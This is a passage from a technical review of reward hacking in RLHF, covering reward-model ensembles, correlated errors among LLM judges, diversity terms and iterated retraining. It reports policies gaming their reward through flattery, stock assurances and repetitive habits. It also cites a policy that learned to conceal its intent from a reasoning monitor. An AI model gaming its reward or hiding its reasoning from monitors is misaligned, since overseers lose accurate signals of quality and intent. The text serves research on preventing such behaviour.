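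Studies of language models as judges use reference labels instead. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that ten judges built from five open-weight models had an average error correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each 91 to 93 percent accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making the three equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges. Some of that overlap could come from mistakes in the reference labels, because accurate judges would all be marked wrong on the mislabeled items.

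Panels with less correlated errors didn't always make better decisions. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six frontier models doubled its effective size, from 1.88 to 3.83, and raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0 percent to 91.5 percent. But the panel of three judges, with an effective size of 1.41, reached 93.3 percent.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. About half of the confusions on those items came from overusing the label "contradiction", which was correct for only 16.5 percent of the whole set.

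Unlike these judges, the four evaluators in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* scored a policy during its training. One was the policy itself, which kept changing, and the other three were frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Each estimated the probability that "Yes" was the right reply to the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the average of the logarithms of these probabilities. One very low estimate therefore reduces the reward sharply. Three estimates of 0.99 and one of 0.01 give the same reward as four of 0.31.

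The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, but accuracy still collapsed late in training while the reward kept rising. The policy had returned to formulaic reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed. When the policy was its own sole evaluator, such reasoning had included stock assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion. The evaluators' disagreement was not reported, but the rising reward suggests that they rarely objected firmly to the wrong answers.

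### Forcing the members apart

The retraining loop targets shared errors directly by pushing the members' scores apart on the policy's own outputs. But the diversity term depends only on how close the scores are, so it pushes them apart whether the members agree on a correct score or a wrong one.

Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, build on an identity that gives the exact cost. For an output of true quality $q$,

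$$s^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i - q)^2 \;-\; (\bar r - q)^2.$$

Squared disagreement is the members' average squared error minus the squared error of their mean. In the three-feature example, retraining changed the two members' scores for the exploit from 4 and 4 to 10 and −2 but left their mean unchanged. Squared disagreement rose from 0 to 36, so the members' average squared error must have risen by 36. This increase is the same whether the output is an exploit or, as in the version with a helpful trait, a good answer.

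Jeffares and colleagues trained image classifiers jointly on the loss of their combined prediction, an objective that implicitly rewards diversity. The classifiers shifted their predictions in opposite directions, which raised diversity but left the ensemble's prediction the same, a behavior the paper calls "learner collusion." This artificial diversity did not carry over beyond the training data. On ImageNet photographs, five small networks trained jointly reached 62.7 percent accuracy, compared with 68.1 percent for five trained separately.

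Good members also agree more often on correct answers than on shared errors. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, compared nearly 600 ensembles of image classifiers. Rewarding disagreement improved ensembles of small networks but harmed those of large ones. They attribute the harm to the large networks' many confident, correct predictions, on which members can differ only by becoming less accurate. Both studies rewarded diversity on labeled data, where the loop would keep the members in agreement. On policy outputs, only what the labels imply about those outputs would limit the members' disagreement.

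A better diversity term would not solve this, because the loop gets no new information about quality. The members come from the labels and a pretrained model, the policy comes from the members and the reference model, and the new outputs come from the policy. Retraining then combines those outputs with the old labels. Each step uses only material the developer already had and random numbers. By the data-processing inequality, processing data cannot add information about its source, so the retrained scores can't contain more information about true quality than the original labels and pretrained models did.

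They may still make better use of it. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, make the best case for forced disagreement. They take a trained classifier $\hat h$ and train a critic $h'$ to agree with it on the labeled distribution $S$ but disagree on unlabeled inputs from a new distribution $T$. Writing $\epsilon$ for the rate of error or disagreement, their bound is, apart from a term for sampling noise,

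$$\epsilon_T(\hat h) \;\le\; \epsilon_S(\hat h) + \epsilon_T(\hat h, h') - \epsilon_S(\hat h, h').$$

The bound holds if, by this measure, the correct labeling differs from the classifier no more than the critic does. Across many image benchmarks it held almost every time, even when accuracy fell by as much as 70 percent.

If the members of a reward ensemble agree on an output despite a strong diversity term, the labels probably determine its score, and the agreement deserves more trust than agreement reached without that term. If the term makes them disagree, that shows only that the score could be wrong.

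An optimizing policy weakens even the reassuring result. Rosenfeld and Garg defend their assumption by noting that the correct labeling is fixed and was not chosen to make the classifier look bad. But a policy does choose the reward model's inputs in response to that model, and it favors those the model overrates. The critics in their method are also linear functions of features learned from the labeled data. If those features represent flattery as a small amount of quality, no such critic can separate the two, so the critics will still agree with the reward model where it is wrong.

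Giving less weight to disagreement near the labeled data would preserve some correct agreement. In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) point out that where the labeled and new inputs overlap, the critic has to both agree and disagree with the classifier, so it disagrees more than necessary. They train a second classifier to distinguish the two sets and weight the disagreement on each new input by the probability that it belongs to the new set. This made the error bounds tighter while keeping them reliable. In the loop, the same weighting would concentrate disagreement on unfamiliar outputs, but it would still fall on good and bad ones alike.

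### Evidence from outside the ensemble

Fresh human labels are the most direct remedy. In the example with outputs A and B, one reliable comparison would show which case was real. Disagreement can't identify which outputs to label when all members share an error, so some labels should go to randomly chosen outputs that every member rates highly. If 5 percent of those outputs are exploits, 100 labels have a 99.4 percent chance of including at least one. If 1 percent are, the chance is 63 percent. Random sampling is more likely to find an exploit once the policy has begun to rely on it, because the policy then produces it often.

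Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small trusted set to find shared mistakes, but the new labels must not contain the same mistake. If annotators overrate flattery as much as the members do, more of their comparisons will agree with the members' scores and won't reveal the error.

Exact checks avoid that problem where they exist. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* reports runs in which the policy evaluated itself and the evaluator's prompt included the true answer for a small share of problems. When 10 percent of evaluations included the answer, accuracy stayed stable through long training. With 1 percent, it declined only slightly.

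So few checks may have sufficed because the reward uses a logarithm. Persuading the evaluator to go from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the reward by about 0.1, but a drop from 0.99 to 0.0001 on a checked problem lowers it by 9.2, so a 1 percent chance of such a drop cancels nearly all of the gain. A reward with a narrower range might need more checks.

A check also needs some answers to pass. The language model that Afrin and Shihab tested solved none of the problems in a programming set, so the check could not distinguish its answers. Finding a shared error is also much easier than proving that none remains. Afrin and Shihab derived a certificate that limits the error of the selected answer, but with 80 pairs of mathematics answers its bound was too wide to exclude anything. They estimate that a useful certificate would take about 100,000 pairs.

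### Are unfamiliar outputs poor?

A developer with neither labels nor checks can still assume that outputs unlike familiar ones are probably scored too high. Adv-RM relies on a stronger version of this assumption when it automatically records its adversarial outputs as the worse ones.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies the idea to best-of-$n$ selection by subtracting a penalty from the reward. If the penalty is small for the language model's typical responses and large for atypical ones, the corrected reward should be below true quality for exploits and close to true quality for good responses. This reasoning relies on the assumption that good responses are typical.

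Caution about unfamiliar outputs can be justified even if they are not poor on average. Let true quality have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let a score equal quality plus independent Gaussian error. If the error variance is 0.25 for familiar outputs and 4 for unfamiliar ones, a familiar output with a score of 4 has an expected quality of 3.2, while an unfamiliar output with the same score has an expected quality of 0.8. High scores among unfamiliar outputs are mostly due to luck or exploitation. However, the error variance of 4 has to include error that all members share, so the developer cannot calculate it from their disagreement.

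The conclusion also depends on the assumed mean. If unfamiliar outputs had an average quality of 3, the one with a score of 4 would have an expected quality of 3.2, the same as the familiar output. This could happen when the unfamiliar outputs come from a policy that training has really improved. Xu and colleagues warn that too much pessimism underestimates high-quality policies and so excludes them during training. This exclusion is hard to notice because nobody sees the answers the policy would have learned to write.

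The assumption is most reasonable when the reference model is already good and a bad output would do serious harm. It is least reasonable when training is meant to find answers better than any in the data. A developer can test it by having people judge a sample of unfamiliar, high-scoring outputs, but then any shared error is revealed by their labels rather than by disagreement among the reward models.

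Engineered disagreement also misses familiar exploits, such as the lists in the dialogue experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues. If the reference model put lists in 8 percent of its answers, raising that share to half would take a KL divergence of only 0.6, and each answer with a list would look ordinary.

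## Does retraining on policy outputs keep up with the policy?

A policy keeps changing while its reward models are being retrained, so retraining works only if the models learn to disagree on an exploit before it dominates the policy's outputs, and continue to disagree on it afterward. A developer who relies on built-in disagreement doesn't have this problem, because the reward stays fixed.

### How the loop can fail

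The simplest problem is delay. Suppose training doubles the odds of an exploit every 10 steps. A developer who samples 32 outputs can expect to see the exploit once it makes up one output in 32, which is 50 steps before it makes up half of them. A developer who samples 1,000 can expect to see it at one output in 1,000, which is 100 steps before that point. Sampling 30 times as many outputs only doubles the warning time, so small, frequent samples are a more efficient way to keep up.

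Old exploits can also return. In the three-feature example, the first round of retraining left the two members with weights of $(1, 0.5, 0.9)$ and $(1, -0.5, -0.3)$ on quality, length and flattery. The policy then moved to the short, flattering answer $(1, -7.7, 6.4)$, which both members scored at 2.9. If a second round trains them to differ on that answer alone, again up to a spread of 6, one of two results follows, depending on a tiny initial difference in their scores.

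| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1's weights | (1, 0.04, 1.28) | (1, 0.96, 0.52) |
| Member 2's weights | (1, −0.04, −0.68) | (1, −0.96, 0.08) |
| Minimum score of the first exploit, (1, 0, 10) | −5.8 | 1.8 |
| Output with the highest minimum score | (1, −10, 0.4) | (1, −2.2, 9.8) |
| That output's minimum score | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Its true value | 0.8 | −3.9 |

The loop nearly succeeds in case 1. In case 2, the second round undoes the first, and the policy returns almost to its original exploit. The developer could prevent this by keeping the first exploit in the training set. But two members always agree along some mix of length and flattery, so the policy would still have a direction to exploit.

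Storing more outputs could also make the disagreement less useful, because the diversity term increases it on good outputs as well as bad ones. After enough rounds, the reward models might disagree on everything unfamiliar, and their disagreement would only keep the policy near the reference model, as a KL penalty does.

The members and the policy may also chase each other without settling. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, analyze this using the theory of performative prediction, which concerns predictions that change what they predict. A reward model with parameters $\phi$ is *performatively stable* if

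$$\phi = \arg\min_{\phi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}(\phi)}\big[\ell(x,y;\phi')\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$ is the distribution of prompts and outputs after a policy has optimized against $\phi$, and $\ell$ is the training loss. Retraining a stable reward model on that policy's outputs gives back the same reward model. The theory guarantees rapid convergence if the loss is smooth and strongly convex, and if small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the outputs.

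Reinforcement learning generally violates the condition on outputs. Wolf and colleagues used a KL penalty weight of $\beta = 0.0001$. At that weight, raising an output's score by 0.001 makes it about 22,000 times more likely, relative to other outputs, under the optimal policy. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the example shows why a weak KL penalty makes it hard for the loop to settle.

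### Updating the reward model before every policy step

If delay were the main problem, very frequent updates should solve it. Su and colleagues tested this with CoRe, a method for training a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters. CoRe's reward model scores the generator's latents, which are compressed and still noisy versions of a video, without decoding them into pictures.

The generator was first optimized against a fixed reward model. Motion in the table is the "dynamic degree" score from VBench, a video benchmark. The last two rows are also VBench scores.

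| | Start | Step 500 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.636 | 0.673 | 0.742 |
| Motion | 68.1 | 54.2 | 27.8 |
| Image quality | 67.9 | 67.1 | 64.2 |
| Subject consistency | 96.4 | 97.0 | 97.6 |

The generator increasingly made still videos, which raised consistency because a subject that doesn't move looks the same in every frame. This run included a term that kept the generator close to real videos; without it, the videos collapsed within 100 updates. Another fixed-reward result for step 500 has motion at 67 and image quality at 60, so the damage seems to take different forms.

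CoRe updates the reward model ten times before each generator update, using newly generated videos each time. The reward model learns to score a preferred real video above both a generated one and a real one that people liked less. The comparison between real videos keeps the reward model from succeeding just by recognizing real footage.

Frequent updates to the reward model did not prevent collapse. In one version, the generator was trained to reach a fixed score of 0.9. Its motion score rose to 90, then fell to 19 by step 750. With a higher learning rate, the collapse came at step 450. The reward model was trained on real videos throughout, but the generator's only target based on them was the term from the fixed-reward run.

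The reward model could barely tell real videos from generated ones and scored both at about 0.55. Generated videos therefore could not reach the target score of 0.9, and the reward kept pushing the generator toward higher scores even when it provided little useful information. CoRe instead stops pushing once a generated video scores as high as a real one for the same prompt. It also pulls the generated video's features toward those of the real one.

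Su and colleagues compared these objectives by training the generator from the same starting point for about 100 more updates with each. The motion score ended at 57 with the fixed target and 69 with the relative one. Adding the pull toward real features raised it to between 82 and 87, depending on the run. Image quality in the main CoRe result was 64.4, about the same as at the end of the fixed-reward run, so the improvement in motion did not extend to image quality.

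For an ensemble, this suggests the retraining loop needs a stopping point as well as fresh outputs. For example, a policy could stop gaining reward once an output's minimum score matches that of a good reference answer. But this would remove the incentive to improve on the reference, which is a serious drawback when training is meant to find better answers than people have written.

CoRe has only one reward model, so the experiment can't show whether disagreement among reward models would have predicted the still videos. It also can't show that the anchored generator is stable in the long term, because that generator had received only about 200 updates, including the warm start, and the version that later collapsed still had a motion score of 78 at a similar point.

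### New labels in every round

Wolf and colleagues studied a much slower loop that collects new preference labels. In each round, a 410-million-parameter policy generates two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labels which is better. The researchers train a new reward model with 70 or 160 million parameters on these labels, then train the policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for nearly every setting.

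Overoptimization decreased with each round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, while in the fourth it stayed positive. Gains were small after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth in every setting.

Training each new reward model on all the labels collected so far worked best. The main reason seems to be the larger number of labels rather than the inclusion of old exploits. When Wolf and colleagues kept the number of labels constant, sampling from every round worked only slightly better than using the newest labels alone.

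Restarting the policy from the reference model each round was the most reliable choice. A policy that continued from its previous state overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Its outputs had become less varied, so a corrected reward model had fewer alternatives to reinforce. The loop described earlier also resumes training the same policy, so it could fail to recover for the same reason. Restarting would avoid this, but the policy would have to relearn its real improvements each time.

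One part of the study combined retraining with an ensemble made up of the reward models from every round to date. An older member might still penalize an exploit that the newest one no longer does. With 70-million-parameter models, the mean of the members' scores did no better than the newest model alone. With 160 million parameters, both the mean and the minimum improved substantially and by the fourth round approached the results of pooling all the labels. The members differed because they had trained on different policies' outputs, not because of a diversity term. Each member also had labels for the outputs it trained on, which the disagreement loop would not have.

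### Reweighting old labels

Retraining can also reuse the labels a developer already has. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model on the original pairs but give more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to write. The weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

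If the current policy is twice as likely as the reference model to write each output in a pair, that pair counts four times as much. With unlimited labels, this weighting produces the reward model that best predicts preferences between the current policy's own outputs. The weighting helps when a reward model is too simple to be accurate on all outputs, because the model can then be accurate on those the current policy tends to write. It can't help with an exploit that appears in none of the labeled pairs.

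In a gold-reward experiment on Reddit summaries, a 1-billion-parameter policy trained with PPO beat the reference summaries 62.9 percent of the time. Retraining the reward model twice raised this to 73.6 percent. A policy based on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 improved from 80.5 to 89.6 percent.

The weights themselves may contribute little to the result. The ratios become extreme for long outputs, so Ackermann and colleagues cap each one at 10 and then raise it to the power 0.001. A pair can then count for at most 1.0023 times its normal weight, and a pair that has become $e^{100}$ times less likely still keeps about 90 percent of its weight.

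The method also measures the KL penalty from the policy at the start of each stage instead of from the original reference model. In a single-seed comparison, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 percent, and the full method reached 71.7 percent. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came without any change to the reward model.

Retraining the reward model more often made the final policy worse. Updating it every 100,000 training samples worked better than updating it at shorter intervals, and every 10,000 was much too often. Ackermann and colleagues suspect the cause is PPO's value function, which estimates expected reward and has to be relearned whenever the reward model changes. A developer therefore has to weigh the risk of responding late to an exploit against the disruption from each update.

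Ackermann and colleagues also tested a method that retrains the reward model on the policy's outputs with automatic labels. The method samples ten answers to each prompt, groups those with the same meaning, and labels answers from the largest group as better than the rest. Their version did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four comparisons. Retraining on new outputs can thus make a reward model worse if the labels are unreliable.

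Other methods follow the policy even more closely. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model at every training step, using the reward model's own scores to sort the policy's current outputs into good and bad. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activations, with little overhead. But faster updates alone would not correct a confident error, because a reward model that overrates an exploit and then learns from its own scores will learn to keep overrating it.

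### Writing penalties during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, follow the policy without retraining the reward model or using disagreement. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent outputs along with their reward scores. It looks for bad habits in the outputs that training is reinforcing and writes at most one new penalty. A second, smaller language model checks every output against the current list. Each penalty that applies lowers the reward by 0.5:

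$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - 0.5\,\sum_{j} h_j(x,y),$$

where $h_j$ is 1 if the output shows habit $j$ and 0 otherwise. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled outputs trigger it.

The method, called Dynalize, ran for 200 steps on two tasks that have no exact check of quality. Language model judges rated counseling conversations from 1 to 6 and stories from 0 to 100.

| | Counseling: best | Counseling: final | Stories: best | Stories: final |
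|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The language model that wrote the penalties was also the judge, but two other judges found similar or larger final differences on the counseling task.

Without penalties, about 60 percent of counseling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. These habits are flaws only when repeated across outputs, so an ensemble that scores one output at a time might not disagree about them. A language model that reads 32 outputs together can detect the repetition.

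The penalties also use a judgment from outside the reward model, so they can correct errors that all members of a reward ensemble share. But they reflect the preferences and blind spots of the language model that writes them, and they can penalize only habits that the policy already shows. A policy might also learn to hide a habit from the model that checks for it. Wang and colleagues' survey describes a similar case in coding, where a policy trained against a monitor of its reasoning learned to conceal its intent and continued to exploit the environment.

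### Schedules, anchors and costs

The table compares the four main methods. An anchor is whatever keeps the changing reward tied to real quality.

| Method | How often the reward changes | Anchor | New human labels | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated RLHF | After 6,000 PPO steps, for four rounds | Labels for each round's outputs | Yes; a gold model supplied them for 1,000 prompts per round | 35 hours on one A100 GPU |
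| Reweighted labels | After 100,000 samples, usually for two or three stages | The original labels | No | 19 percent more time than PPO |
| CoRe | Ten updates before each generator update | Real videos and existing preferences | No | 8 GPU hours on H100s |
| Evolving penalties | At most one new penalty every five steps | A language model's view of bad habits | No | No total given; one judge pass for each of about 100,000 outputs |

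The costs come from experiments with models of very different sizes, so they aren't comparable across methods. Update frequency doesn't predict success. Updating the reward model before every generator step still led to collapse without the right anchor, while four slow rounds with new labels reduced overoptimization.

PET alternates between selecting outputs and updating its reward model at every gradient step, but it finishes before policy training begins, so it doesn't have to keep up with a policy. Adv-RM also runs its two rounds before policy training, using three times the compute of ordinary RLHF.

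Labels constrain the reward models less in the disagreement loop than in iterated RLHF, because the loop's old labels may carry no information about the policy's new outputs. Labeling a few policy outputs in each round would constrain them better, but it would also bring the loop closer to iterated RLHF with a pessimistic ensemble and remove the advantage of needing no new labels.

### Are a few rounds enough?

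The loop would be much more practical if it had to run only a few times, and some evidence suggests that a few rounds may be enough. Wolf and colleagues saw little improvement after three rounds. In a longer run with one seed, Ackermann and colleagues saw the win rate rise from 68.6 percent with two stages to 71.7 percent with three, 74.4 percent with four and 74.9 percent with five. Adv-RM's attack stopped succeeding after two rounds.

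But performance can level off while exploits remain. Wolf and colleagues also compared the score distributions of the reward model and the gold model, which still moved apart at high KL divergence in every round. Their small reward models may have reached their capacity, or 1,000 new prompts may have been too few to improve them further.

Baldo and colleagues provide the clearest evidence against stopping early. They paired the exploits found during the counseling run with better answers to the same prompts, and added about 15,000 of these pairs to the reward model's original 30,000. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one (78.6 percent against 78.5), but a new policy still exploited it, mostly in different ways. This was only one round of retraining, so it doesn't rule out success after three or four, but a developer who stopped there would have wrongly thought the reward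 model was secure.

New penalties also continued to appear late in training. Of the 35 across the two tasks, 13 first entered the list after step 100, including counseling penalties at steps 177, 182 and 187 of 200. In the story task, a penalty for excessive length entered the list at step 25, left it, and had to be restored at step 45, so an exploit can come back once its penalty is removed.

The policy may have been finding fewer new exploits late in training than the dates of the penalties suggest. The method adds at most one penalty at a time, so some habits may have gone unpenalized while it dealt with others. Several late counseling penalties also resemble earlier ones. At step 57, for example, the method added a penalty for explaining why a suggested tool works, and at step 162 it added one for explaining why a technique works. The policy may have been finding ways around the earlier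 wording, or the language model may have been describing much the same habit twice.

The number of rounds needed probably depends on how long the policy will train. Wolf and colleagues used 6,000 steps in every round, so the leveling off they saw after three rounds doesn't show how the last reward model would hold up over 60,000 steps. A developer could test this by freezing the reward model after the final round, training the policy well past the planned stopping point, and having people judge its outputs along the way. If quality falls while the reward rises, the policy has found outputs that the reward model overrates and that the earlier rounds missed.
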